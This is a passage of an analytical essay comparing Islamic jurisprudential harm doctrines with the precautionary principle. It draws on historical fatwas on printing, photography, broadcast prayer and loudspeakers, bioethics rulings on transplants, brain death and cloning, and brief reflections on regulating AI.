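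Hasim and colleagues consider the Rio approach very close to Islamic teaching. They cite the treaty of Hudaybiyya, in which the Prophet put off a pilgrimage for a year to avoid war with the Meccans, and the trench that the Muslims dug to defend Medina. But neither harm was unlikely, since the Meccans were blocking the road in the first case and marching on the city in the second.

Blocking the means and the precautionary principle differ mainly in the evidence they require before anyone acts. In the classical cases of blocking the means, jurists knew how the harm would happen, as with grapes being made into wine, but were unsure whether people would bring it about. The precautionary principle addresses cases like asbestos, where people were unsure whether the substance caused disease at all.

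Suppose toxicologists see a 10% chance that a new pesticide causes birth defects. Under the Rio principle, a government could not use the remaining doubt as a reason to delay affordable protection, and under Wingspread it should act. A jurist who requires preponderant belief would leave the pesticide on sale. Even Malik's rule about frequent harm does not clearly cover this case, because it concerned wrongs known to happen often, while the 10% measures the experts' uncertainty about whether the pesticide causes birth defects at all. Jurists such as al-Burhani, who also consider how dangerous the outcome is, could more easily justify restricting it.

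### Sin, proof and who decides

Blocking the means also protects people from sin, which no version of the precautionary principle does. The Malaysian ruling against FaceApp, for example, rested partly on the fear that users would go on to imitate the opposite sex. The precautionary principle, however, protects things that the classical jurists seldom considered. A government can invoke it to save a species with no known use, whereas a jurist would have to connect the loss to one of the five protected interests or to humanity's role as God's steward on earth.

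The two also start from opposite positions on the burden of proof, which the presumption of permissibility puts on the objector and Wingspread puts on the proponent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, putting the burden on the proponent means that a company has to show its product is safe up to some threshold, not absolutely safe as people sometimes assume, and the dispute is over where to set that threshold. Moving the burden also changes who looks for evidence. A company that has to show its product is safe will test it, but one that may sell until somebody proves harm could prefer not to find out whether its product is harmful.

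Ijaiya puts the burden on the proponent too, but he takes this from environmental law, not from the jurists. A 1992 Nigerian statute requires developers to assess a project's environmental effects before they build. He reports that in 2014 Tunji Braithwaite went to court to stop a building in Lagos that a bank had put up without complying with the statute. Such a claim does not require proof that the building would hurt anyone. A Muslim ruler could create the same duty through sharia-based governance, but could not derive it from blocking the means alone.

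A mufti can block a means on his own authority, while the Wingspread participants wanted affected people to have a say in the decision. The Malaysian panel was closer to the Wingspread approach, since it included Buddhist, Hindu and Christian representatives as well as an official from the government's Islamic affairs department.

### The duty to repel possible harm

Islamic theology has a closer counterpart to the strong principle than blocking the means. Mu'tazili and Twelver Shi'i theologians taught that reason itself obliges people to repel possible harm (*daf' al-darar al-muhtamal*). They used this to explain why someone who does not yet believe in God, and so has no reason to obey scripture, must still look into religion:

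1. People hear that there is a God who will punish those who ignore him.
2. Until they investigate, they cannot rule this out, so they face a possible harm of the gravest kind.
3. Reason requires them to repel such a harm if they can.
4. They can repel it only by finding out whether the claim is true, so they must investigate.

*Al-Kafi*, an early collection of Shi'i hadith, attributes a related argument to the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq. Speaking to a sceptic about the pilgrims at Mecca, he said that if the pilgrims were right, they would be saved and the sceptic would perish, but if the sceptic was right, they would all end up the same. The Ash'aris, one of the main schools of Sunni theology, denied that reason alone could impose a duty, and based the duty to investigate on revelation.

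The argument needs no estimate of probability, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about a speculative harm. But it works so well in theology because the possible loss is unlimited and the argument requires only an inquiry, which takes only some time and thought. Applied to technology, it is a good reason to make a developer test a product before releasing it, but a much weaker reason to ban the product. If the ban might also cause harm, the duty applies to both choices and gives no reason to prefer either.

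### Precaution and exemption in Shi'i law

This duty caused a problem for Twelver jurists. If an act might be forbidden, someone who does it might be punished in the next life, and punishment is a harm. People would then have to avoid every act whose status was in doubt.

The Usulis, who form the large majority of Twelver jurists today, avoid this result through the principle of exemption (*bara'a*). When a jurist has searched properly and found no evidence of a prohibition, people are free to act. Usulis argue that it would be wrong for God to punish people for breaking a rule he had not made known to them, so they have no possible punishment to avert. They also cite a hadith that relieves the Prophet's community of responsibility for what it does not know. Most Akhbaris instead required precaution (*ihtiyat*), which meant avoiding acts that might be prohibited.

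Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr (d. 1980), an Iraqi Usuli, accepted part of the Akhbari case. He thought that, by reason alone, people would have to respect even a possible command from God, and that they are exempt only because God has given permission in the texts. He therefore started from precaution, though in practice he reached much the same rulings as other Usulis.

These arguments concern punishment by God, so they do not settle what to do about a possible injury in this world. Akhund al-Khurasani (d. 1911), whose *Kifayat al-usul* is still a standard textbook in Shi'i seminaries, held that people need not always avoid a worldly harm, even a certain one, because they sometimes have good reason to accept it. Someone may wear out his back to bring in a harvest, for instance. This reasoning is convincing for harms people take on themselves, but much less so for harms they impose on others.

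Usulis require precaution in some cases. If one of two bowls of water is impure and nobody knows which, a worshipper may use neither for washing, because the impurity is certain and only its location is in doubt. The rule no longer applies when there are too many possibilities. When someone told the fifth Imam, Muhammad al-Baqir, that people had been seen putting something from a carcass into cheese, he asked whether cheese should be forbidden all over the earth because of one place.

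They are also stricter where life is at stake. A hunter who sees a shape in the bushes and cannot tell whether it is a deer or a person may not shoot, even if it is more likely to be a deer. Exemption would normally protect him, since he does not know that the shot is forbidden, but here the possibility of killing a person is enough to rule it out.

The hunter example is probably the closest Islamic law comes to the strong precautionary principle. But the hunter can wait and look again, and he loses at most one deer. Jurists do not forbid driving, though every trip carries a small chance of killing someone. Anyone who used the hunter example to oppose a technology would have to show that people would lose little by waiting and could use the time to learn more.

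In *Sad al-Dharāʾiʿ*, Hobballah and Khaki (2025) argue that Shi'i jurists reached preventive bans through precaution and the prohibition on assisting in sin, without explicitly adopting the doctrine of blocking the means. Wan Hassan and Md Noor instead list the doctrine as a source of law for the Shi'a. Hobballah and Khaki's account is more exact, because jurists can forbid the same sale of grapes to a winemaker for different reasons.

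### Iranian comparisons with French law

*A Comparative Study of the Principle of Precaution in Modern Law* (2022), by two Iranian scholars of private law, looks for an Islamic basis for the principle, which France and Belgium have adopted. It identifies two conditions for precaution: a suspected risk and a fear of heavy or irreparable damage. The paper distinguishes the principle from the duty to repel probable damage, and bases the principle on the rule of precaution in matters of life, honour and serious property.

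The hunter's case seems the better choice because the hunter has to protect somebody else, as a factory owner must under French law, while the theologians' duty required people to protect themselves. According to the paper, the state could also punish those who ignore serious risks, either with discretionary penalties (*ta'zir*) or under its duty to maintain order.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Precautionary Principle in Civil Liability*, by a law professor in Qom, reports that French judges deciding claims for damages now treat a failure to anticipate or assess a risk as a fault in itself. The author thinks Iranian law can reach the same position through the no-harm hadith and the rule of *tasbib*, which makes people liable for harm they cause indirectly.

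The argument is sound when applied to fault. If a factory never checked whether its waste was poisonous, its ignorance should not excuse it after someone falls ill. It is harder to see who could claim damages if nobody falls ill, because compensation normally requires an actual loss.

### Trade in living modified organisms

Muslim scholars in Malaysia and Indonesia have applied these ideas to living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, governs trade in them. An exporter must notify a country before first sending it modified seeds for planting. The country may require the exporter to assess the risks, and it may refuse the seeds even if scientists are unsure how much harm they could do. Ansari and Wartini (2013), in *Precautionary principle under the cartagena protocol on transboundary movement of LMOs*, describe this as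 a high standard of precaution, but say it must rest on risk assessment.

The Islamic case for the system starts from the idea that people are God's stewards of the earth and must treat one another justly in using it. The principle of unrestricted public interest allows a ruler to protect health and farmland, and blocking the means allows him to stop a harmful import.

Public interest provides most of the justification. Notification and assessment cost the exporter some money and delay the import, but they may reveal a danger, so public interest is enough to justify them. Blocking the means requires a link between a particular seed and a particular harm. Suppose trials show that a crop designed to survive weedkiller often breeds with weeds on neighbouring farms and passes the resistance on. A Maliki could forbid the import because the harm is frequent. But if the only objection is that the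 crop might affect people's health in some unknown way decades from now, most jurists would call that a slight supposition. A ruler who refused the seeds for that reason would need to rely on the treaty and his own discretion.

Haseeb Ansari and Wartini (2014) argue in *Application of precautionary principle in international trade law and international environmental law* that the World Trade Organization's dispute body should apply the precautionary principle liberally, and they call for a strong version of it on behalf of the world's poor. But a strong version could also hurt the poor. Peru and Germany have restricted the growing of genetically modified crops, and according to IISD, critics warned that such bans would reduce the food supply, especially in developing countries.

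Other Muslim scholars considered the same uncertainty and did not call for a ban. *The three main monotheistic religions and gm food technology* reports on a 1998 seminar in Kuwait that the Academy helped to organise. The participants acknowledged fears that modified food might harm people and the environment, but concluded that no Islamic law prevented the genetic modification of crops and animals. Their conclusion follows the presumption of permissibility, which fears do not override without evidence.

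### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Since every option carries some such risk, the strong form forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

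Japan faced such a choice after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. It closed most of its nuclear plants and imported fossil fuels to replace them, which raised energy prices and greenhouse gas emissions. The strong principle, applied to every risk, would have forbidden Japan both to keep the plants open and to close them.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume that nature is harmless, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The maxim that averting harm comes first has the same defect when it is read as absolute.

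Defenders of the principle reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. The economist Alan Randall notes that most versions cover only severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes two tests for a precaution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. It must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that calls for it does not also forbid it, and it must be the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

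For centuries, jurists have had a rule much like Steel's test of consistency, which is that harm is not removed by its like. Another rule lets them choose the lesser of two evils, and *Trolley Problem; Comparative Study of Islamic Jurisprudence and American Law* compares it with a similar rule in American law. A jurist could have used these rules to compare the dangers of nuclear power with those of coal and gas, and to choose the smaller.

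The comparison is harder when nobody knows the odds. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink there. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5, the results are as follows:

| | If iron would save the lake | If the lake will recover anyway | If the lake will die anyway |
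|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities disagree here. *Maximin* selects the choice with the better worst result, so it favours doing nothing (−12) over adding iron (−17). *Minimax regret* selects the choice that could fall least short of the alternative. Adding iron could turn out 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding iron, so this rule favours adding iron. Philosophers have defended each rule as the true meaning of precaution.

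A jurist would first ask how likely the iron is to save the lake. Adding it does less harm on average than leaving it out if the chance is above 5/12, or about 42%. A jurist who insisted on preponderant belief would require a chance above 50%. If biologists could give no estimate, Ibn Taymiyya's ruling against impure medicine suggests leaving the iron out, because it would certainly do harm and might not save the lake.

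The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when nobody can reliably estimate the odds, the threat is realistic, the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about what they might gain beyond the safe result. The Shi'i hunter's case meets these conditions fairly well, since he might kill someone and stands to gain only a deer. A technology that might cure diseases fails the last condition, because patients care a great deal about the gain.

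The juristic rules escape Sunstein's objection, but partly because most jurists are less cautious than the strong precautionary principle requires. They disregard slight suppositions, so a remote danger from a technology and a remote danger from banning it do not cancel each other out. When the evidence does not settle the matter, they apply a presumption, which for a new technology usually favours its maker. However, a jurist who applied the rule about slight suppositions strictly would also ignore a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which Sunstein would not.

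## How jurists ruled on printing, photography, radio and loudspeakers

Muslim jurists have been ruling on new communication devices for about three hundred years, so we can compare what they feared with what happened. In 2023 Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, cited the oldest case, printing, when he warned that a country that overregulated AI could decline as the Ottoman Empire did after it refused the printing press. Fortune (2023) dates this refusal to 1515. Al Olama saw similar worries in both cases, including job losses, misinformation and social upheaval.

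### The supposed ban on printing

The historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats two supposed Ottoman bans on printing by Muslims as a rumour that began in Europe. Sultan Bayezid II is usually said to have issued the first in 1485, and his son Selim I the second in 1515. Her teacher Ann Blair (2023) writes in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* that earlier writers had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban.

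Murad III issued a decree on printed books in 1588. According to Leber (2025), in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, it let two Italian merchants import books printed in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian, and told officials not to interfere. A later decree, from 1727, authorised a Muslim to open a press in Istanbul.

Schwartz traced the story of a ban to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote in 1584 that Bayezid and Selim had forbidden printed books on pain of death, but he gave no evidence. An Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner, and who spoke their language, later denied that there was any ban. Two centuries after Thevet, an official at the French royal library supplied the date 1515, citing manuscript notes that nobody can now identify.

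There may still have been some resistance to printing. Jews were printing in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians by 1567, yet the first Turkish press opened only in 1727. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* mentions an attempt to start a press in the later seventeenth century that failed after religious scholars warned that copyists would lose their income, though nobody can verify the account. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents tax receipts printed from blocks in the 1690s, which the government or forgers may have printed.

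The economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, emphasise that the Ottomans adopted new weapons quickly but waited almost three centuries to approve printing in Turkish. They argue that sultans relied on religious scholars for legitimacy and that printing threatened those scholars' influence. Their explanation could be true even if nobody ever issued a ban. The delay would then be an example of political caution, and we could learn little from it about how jurists reason about harm.

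### The permission of 1727

Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Transylvania, opened the press. According to Ekinci's *Printing Press as a Turkish Invention*, he told the grand vizier that many Islamic books had perished when Muslims lost Spain and other lands, and that there were too few calligraphers to copy long works without mistakes. He also argued that printing would lower prices and that Ottoman printers could improve on the error-filled Arabic books coming from Europe.

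The empire's chief mufti, Yenişehirli Abdullah Efendi, approved printing. In Ekinci's version of the fatwa, he did so because it was useful, but wanted people who knew a book's subject to correct it first. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, adds that he named three judges to check the texts and the head of a Sufi lodge to oversee the proofreading. He excluded books on law, Qur'an commentary, hadith and theology.

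The mufti thus argued from public benefit and dealt with the risk of error through inspection. His reason for excluding religious books is less clear. Istanbul Tarihi explains the exclusion as protection for copyists, who reportedly numbered 80,000 in the empire. That would be a weak argument under the harm maxims, which do not protect traders from competition. Fear of misprints is a stronger argument, because a mistake in a printed law book would reach every judge who bought it.

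Sixteen leading scholars wrote endorsements for Müteferrika to print in his first book. In *Blessings of the Printed Work*, Dipratu (2024) finds that most offered only general praise, though two pointed out that a press multiplies books without the labour of copying. Several claimed that other scholars agreed. Dipratu advises caution about this claim, because Müteferrika would probably not have collected so many endorsements if nobody had objected. The endorsements may have saved his press in 1730, when rebels overthrew the sultan and had the grand vizier executed, because many of the endorsers held high office after the revolt.

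Müteferrika printed 12,500 copies of seventeen works between 1729 and 1742, but they sold slowly. After his death, two former judges took over the press and managed only to reprint a dictionary. The fatwa had excluded the books that students and judges used most, so the slow sales are poor evidence of what people would have bought, though Istanbul Tarihi treats them as a sign that the Ottomans had not needed a press any earlier. The exclusion lasted until the early nineteenth century, when a press at Üsküdar, across the Bosphorus, printed a thousand copies of a popular religious primer.

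### Photography

With photography, jurists mainly feared sin. In *The Legal Status of Pictures and Photography*, Taqi Usmani comments on a hadith that angels do not enter a house that contains a dog or a picture. In other hadiths, God punishes image-makers on the Day of Judgment and orders them to bring their creations to life. Jurists usually explained that making an image of a living being imitates God's work. Many added that people might come to worship the image, which is an argument for blocking the means.

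Jurists disagreed about pictures long before the camera. Some early Muslims forbade only statues, which cast a shadow. Dar al-Ifta's *What is the Islamic ruling on photography and drawing humans* mentions a respected scholar of the second Muslim generation who had pictures of a phoenix and a beaver on his bed net. Al-Nawawi, whom the website IslamQA quotes, thought the ban covered flat images too.

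Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i (d. 1935), a mufti of Egypt, wrote a treatise in defence of photography. Tohed's *A comprehensive summary of photography, the purpose of the image* gives his reasoning, which goes as follows:

1. The hadiths forbid making an image that did not exist before, in imitation of a living being that God created.
2. A camera only captures the reflection of something that already exists.
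3. The photographer therefore creates nothing, and the reason for the prohibition is absent.
4. Where the reason for a prohibition is absent, the prohibition does not apply.

Other jurists called the reflection a shadow. SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Ruling on Photography in Islam?* quotes a mufti of Tarim, in Yemen, who argued in almost the same words. Jurists use the same reasoning to allow vinegar made from wine.

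Arabic uses the same word for a photograph and for the images in the hadiths. According to Dar al-Ifta's *What is the ruling on TV photos and camera pictures*, a shared name does not show that the same ruling applies. For example, men may wear artificial silk even though they may not wear silk.

Opponents answered that a person builds the camera and presses the button. In Tohed's *Ruling on Photographs Taken by a Camera*, a jurist dismisses the shadow argument as a modern delusion and applies the same rule to drawings and photographs. His objection shows that the photographer is responsible for the picture. Bakhit could accept that without conceding that the photographer had created anything. But Bakhit's argument is weaker against the fear of idolatry, because someone inclined to venerate a saint's portrait is unlikely to care whether it was painted or photographed.

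Many jurists continued to forbid photography. Fatwa-Online's *Taking photographs* quotes Saudi Arabia's Permanent Committee for fatwas, which forbade photographing any human or animal and told photographers to repent. IslamQA says it knows of no jurist who forbade image-making and later changed his mind.

Even strict jurists made exceptions. In Tohed's *Is It Permissible to Photograph Body Parts?*, a jurist advises against photographing even a hand or a foot but allows photography in cases of necessity. Ibn Baz and other Saudi jurists allowed photographs for passports and identity cards on the same principle, since people cannot easily do without these documents. Under the maxims on necessity, this exception does not extend to holiday photographs.

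Nuh Ali Salman, a former mufti of Jordan, was more permissive. He allowed images that met a legitimate need, whether drawn by hand or made by machine, and cited the dolls that the Prophet's wife Aisha kept in his house. Jurists have also revisited the question as the technology has changed. Rafi Usmani (2018), Taqi's brother, classifies analogue and digital photographs separately. Some South Asian jurists argue that an image on a screen has no lasting form until somebody prints it.

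### The telegraph, radio and television

In Arabia in the 1920s, some of the tribal fighters who had helped bring Ibn Saud, the future king of Saudi Arabia, to power suspected that the telegraph worked by sorcery. When the scholars of Riyadh had to give an opinion in 1927, they declined to call it lawful or forbidden because they did not know what it really was. Their caution helped Ibn Saud, who kept using it. According to a popular story, he later won over doubters by having the Qur'an recited over the new equipment, on the reasoning that no devil could transmit it.

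Egyptian jurists discussed whether news sent by telegraph was reliable enough to count as evidence that somebody had seen the new moon, which marks the start of Ramadan. The telegraph could carry news of a sighting across a country within minutes, but jurists were used to hearing witnesses in person, and a telegraph clerk had seen nothing himself. A false report could make a whole town fast on the wrong day. Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* describes a treatise that Bakhit al-Muti'i wrote on the question before he became mufti of Egypt.

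The Saudi jurist Ibn Uthaymin ruled that someone at home cannot join a prayer in a distant mosque by radio or television. In IslamQA's *It is not correct to pray following the imam on the radio*, he explains that people who pray together must be in one place, in connected rows. He also worried that if praying along with broadcasts were allowed, people would perform all their prayers at home. Malaysia's Federal Territories Mufti office ruled much the same way on live-streamed Friday prayers.

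The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up the question of praying behind an imam by telephone, radio or television after the Covid-19 pandemic, when many mosques had closed. In February 2023 it adopted Resolution 243, which its *Sharia Ruling on Salat behind Telephone, Radio, and Television* (2023) gives in full. Under the resolution, worshippers must pray at the same time and in the same place as the imam, be able to see him or someone who sees him, and hear him directly during at least part of the prayer. Such remote prayer does not meet these conditions, even for worshippers who live close to the imam.

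The Academy's second reason resembles blocking the means. If people could pray by broadcast, they might stop attending and maintaining mosques, which would weaken fellowship and faith. The resolution offers no evidence for this prediction, but the ruling does not depend on it. The presumption of permissibility does not cover worship, so the conditions would rule out prayer by broadcast even if mosque attendance did not fall. The ruling is therefore a poor precedent for technologies outside worship.

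### Loudspeakers

Jurists in South Asia found loudspeakers harder to rule on, because the worshippers were already in the mosque and only the sound had changed. In Hanafi law, worshippers invalidate their prayer if they take cues from someone outside it. They could follow a loudspeaker if it carried the imam's own voice, but if it produced a new sound, they would be following a machine and their prayer would be invalid.

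Fazal summarises a study by Ali Altaf Mian of how the mufti Muhammad Shafi (the father of Taqi and Rafi Usmani) changed his mind about loudspeakers in prayer. Shafi first held that using one invalidated the prayer. He later accepted such prayers as valid but still discouraged the practice. Mian attributes the change to Hanafi methods of reasoning, not only to fashion. The case also shows that a jurist can withdraw a prohibition and still have reservations.

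Neighbours also complained about the noise. *The Acoustics of Muslim Striving* (Khan 2011) begins with a novel set in Lahore just after the partition of India in 1947. An elderly refugee misses the call to prayer in her first house. In her second, beside a mosque, the loudspeaker drowns out her thoughts and makes praying a daily struggle. She calls it a satanic instrument, and the family eventually moves away. Maghribi jurists had long recognised this kind of harm in noisy workshops.

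### Which fears came true

Several of the feared harms did not occur, or not in the form people expected. The telegraph did not involve demons, and there is little sign that family photographs have led Muslims back to idol worship. Başaran finds that religious scholars and calligraphers, who supposedly opposed printing, did much of the work at the Ottoman Imperial Press in the early nineteenth century. The scholars' main complaint was that foreigners were getting jobs they wanted. A senior scholar, Mehmed Esad Efendi, became director of the state's printing works in 1831.

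The prediction that prayer by broadcast would empty the mosques is harder to judge. Most jurists forbade the practice, so few people tried it, and, as with any successful prohibition, nobody knows what would have happened if they had allowed it.

Other harms were real. Printing eventually ended the trade of copying books by hand, though this took generations. Cameras made it easy to expose people without their consent. The debate over shadows and creation did little to protect them, because it concerned the photographer's relationship with God rather than the person in the picture. The rule about windows that overlook a neighbour's house would have protected them better.

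Loudspeakers did disturb people, and in 2021 Saudi Arabia's Islamic affairs ministry cited the no-harm maxim when it restricted mosques' outdoor loudspeakers to the calls to prayer, at no more than a third of full volume. Officials could apply the maxim easily by then because residents had complained and the volume could be turned down.

Some objections were about what a text or rite requires, such as whether a photograph counts as an image, a telegram as testimony, or a relayed voice as the imam's. A jurist who forbade photography because of the hadiths was not predicting worldly harm, so later events did not prove him wrong. Counting such rulings as false alarms makes jurists look worse at judging risk than they were.

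### How far the comparison with AI holds

Al Olama's example is weak because the ban of 1515 probably never existed, but his wider point does not depend on it. He does not oppose all regulation, and Abbas (2025), in *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*, quotes him as supporting necessary rules. The 1727 fatwa is a better example for his case. A restriction that may have begun as a sensible precaution kept the most useful books off the press for more than seventy years, and nobody seems to have set a date for reviewing it.

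The argument from past alarm also has a statistical weakness. Even if printing, photography, radio and loudspeakers had all proved harmless, and AI were a random draw from the same group of technologies, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%. The real evidence is weaker, because some of the feared harms occurred and people remember these devices partly because they became a normal part of life. Examples chosen that way can leave out products such as asbestos, which was also once new and useful.

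A larger difference is that none of the four devices acted by itself. A press printed what a typesetter had arranged, and a loudspeaker repeated what the imam said into it. An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal and take many of them before anyone checks them. Fazal instead argues that AI is new because it changes how people produce knowledge, how they live and who is responsible for what. That contrast is less convincing for printing, which also changed how people produced knowledge.

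People could also reverse decisions about the older devices case by case. A mosque could take down its loudspeaker while a nearby mosque kept its own. Printing was less reversible, since nobody can recall every copy of a book, but a misprinted book cannot copy itself. Users can withdraw many AI systems just as a mosque can remove a loudspeaker. A hospital can stop using a scan-reading program if it makes errors, so a jurist could reasonably permit the program, watch the results and revise the ruling, as Shafi did. This would not work if a developer had published a dangerous model for anyone to copy, or if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

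Even where AI resembles an older device, the old ruling may not apply. Bakhit permitted photographs because a camera captures what is already there. An image generator can produce a face that has never existed, which is close to what he said the hadiths forbid. A jurist who relied only on Bakhit's argument would have reason to allow cameras and prohibit AI portraits, while one who followed Salman could permit both if they met a legitimate need.

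The conditions Abdullah Efendi set when he permitted printing may be the most useful precedent for AI. He allowed it in fields where mistakes mattered less, required experts to check each book, and excluded the most sensitive subjects. A regulator could similarly let an AI system draft letters before allowing it to prescribe medicines. But the judges who corrected Müteferrika's books could read every page before it was printed, whereas nobody can check in advance everything an AI system might do.

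## Harm maxims in rulings on transplants, cloning and genetic engineering

Medicine provides the richest modern record of how jurists judge a technology whose effects are uncertain. Jurists could listen to a loudspeaker themselves, but they depend on doctors when they rule on a failing brain or an altered gene. According to Omnia Health's *Contemporary Islamic bioethics*, three bodies led efforts to bring jurists and scientists together in the 1980s: the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences in Kuwait, a fiqh academy in Mecca, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah. Their resolutions contain detailed conditions, and several governments later passed similar laws.

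Blood transfusion was a fairly simple case. The Qur'an forbids consuming blood (5:3), so jurists asked whether people could receive it through a vein. Ahmad (2026), in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, reports that from 1959 the grand muftis of Egypt and Tunisia allowed it on grounds of necessity. The benefit was immediate, and donors soon replaced the blood they had lost, whereas a donated heart or cornea does not grow back.

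### The dispute over transplants

In a fatwa he wrote after consulting Britain's transplant service, Butt (2022, *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*) sets out the objections to organ donation. Opponents say that cutting organs out of a body violates human dignity, and they cite a hadith that breaking a dead person's bone is like breaking a living person's. Some call the operation mutilation, or a forbidden change to God's creation. Others argue that people do not own their bodies and so cannot give parts of them away. Living donors also undergo surgery that does nothing for their own health.

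Opposing transplants for fear of an organ trade is an argument from blocking the means. The Pakistani mufti Muhammad Shafi warned in 1967 that transplants would lead to the exploitation of the poor. The writer Abu al-A'la Maududi predicted that eventually nothing of the body would be left to bury.

Butt permits transplants that save a life or restore a basic function, mainly because he considers the donor's injury a lesser harm than the patient's death or disability. He reads the hadith about bones as a ban on disrespect, since the Prophet was speaking to a gravedigger who was about to break a bone he had dug up. The comparison of harms is most persuasive when the donor is dead. With a living donor, the harm falls on a healthy person, so Butt also requires that the donor consent and that the injury be too small to disrupt the donor's life.

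Opponents also rely on a maxim, which holds that people may not give away what they may not sell. Butt answers that the maxim's full wording allows for exceptions and that maxims are not binding in themselves.

He judges that legal transplants in poorer countries lead to an organ trade less than half the time, though perhaps still often. That would put them in the disputed class of means, which a follower of Malik would forbid and a follower of al-Shafi'i would not. Butt himself blames the trade on weak government and on a shortage of organs that legal donation would reduce.

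Grundmann (2004), *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation*, provides some evidence for both sides. Until the mid-1990s, many patients from the Gulf travelled to India for organs, which clinics often failed to test properly for HIV. The numbers fell after the practice became illegal in 1995, but Iraq then became the main destination. Shafi was right to expect a trade. But the United Arab Emirates, where many of these patients came from, had no working transplant programme of its own, which supports Butt's point about shortages. A ban on transplants in the Gulf would not have protected poor people in India.

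### The conditions of 1988

The Academy adopted its rules on transplants in February 1988, in *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988). The resolution does not quote the maxims, but most of its conditions closely match one of them.

| Condition | Closest maxim |
|---|---|
| Surgeons may move tissue from one part of a patient's body to another if the benefit outweighs the harm. | The greater harm is removed by the lesser. |
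| A legally competent donor may give blood or skin, which grow back. | Harm is removed. |
| Surgeons may reuse a part they had to remove anyway, such as the cornea of a diseased eye. | Harm is removed. |
| Nobody may take a vital organ, such as the heart, from a living person. | Harm is not removed by its like. |
| Nobody may take an organ if the donor would lose a basic function, as with both corneas. | Harm is not removed by its like. |
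| Surgeons may use a dead person's organ to save a life or restore a basic function. | Necessity permits forbidden things. |
| Nobody may sell an organ. | No single maxim; blocking the means to exploitation is the closest doctrine. |

The link with necessity is plainer in another translation, Le Mans University's *Quotes from the sharia delivered by Saoudi clerics in 1988*, which says the benefit to the patient must be "dictated by necessity". The Academy interpreted necessity broadly enough to include restoring someone's sight. In 1970, Malaysia's national fatwa committee had allowed eye and heart transplants only in desperate situations, according to the Federal Territories Mufti office.

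Taking an organ from a dead person also requires permission, either from the deceased before death or from the heirs afterwards. The authorities may give permission if nobody can identify the body or there are no heirs. This condition is more about authority over the body than about weighing harms. Hammad's *The Ruling on Technological Interventions to Extend Human Life* (2025) traces medical consent to Ibn Qudama, who held a surgeon liable for complications if he cut away a growth without the patient's permission.

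The Academy did not decide whether a donor could give up part of a basic function, or whether a grateful patient could offer the donor a voluntary reward. It also postponed every case it had not listed. In March 1990 it took up three of those cases in separate resolutions, on nerve cells, organs from fetuses and genital transplants.

### Jurists who reject brain death

Surgeons can transplant a heart only if blood has kept it alive until they remove it. Transplants from dead donors therefore became much easier once jurists accepted that a person whose brain had died was dead, even if a machine kept the heart beating. The Academy accepted this by a majority in October 1986.

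Some jurists suspected that doctors would diagnose death carelessly because they wanted organs. One argument was that people who seem dead may return, as in the Qur'anic story of the Companions of the Cave, whom God woke after centuries of sleep. Grundmann also reports that Kuwait's religious affairs ministry accepted brain death in 1981 but withdrew its approval three years later because it wanted more medical evidence.

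The Mecca academy took a middle position in 1987. Doctors could switch off the respirator if three of them agreed that the brain had died, which let families end treatment. But the patient was not legally dead until breathing and circulation had stopped, so surgeons could not take a heart that was still beating.

Ahmad reports that many South Asian scholars still reject brain death as a criterion for death, as does Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, a leading Twelver jurist. For them, a beating heart means life, so removing it kills the patient. Butt, who accepts transplants in general, also forbids surgeons to take organs from brain-dead patients until the heart has stopped irreversibly. Other jurists decline to rule, because the Qur'an says people have little knowledge of the soul (17:85).

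These disagreements affected transplant practice and legislation. *Organ transplantation* (Albar, 2012) reports that Saudi surgeons had transplanted more than 3,600 organs from brain-dead donors by the end of 2008. In Egypt, opposition from influential jurists was still preventing a law on brain death when Grundmann wrote.

Both sides accept that nobody may kill one patient to save another, and both can cite the maxim that certainty does not give way to doubt. They disagree about whether the doctors' tests provide certainty. The number of people waiting for organs is not evidence either way, though it may tempt doctors and officials to decide quickly.

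### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Sekaleshfar (2010) lists alarmed headlines from the Arabic press that March, including "The New Nuclear Bomb" and one reporting that the Saudi mufti wanted Dolly's creators put to death. *Human Cloning through the Eyes of Muslim Scholars* (Ghaly, 2010) analyses two conferences that jurists and scientists then held. At the first conference, in Casablanca in June, some participants wanted to forbid human cloning completely, while others wanted to leave room for exceptions if it proved useful, according to the blog post *human cloning in balance of religion* (2017).

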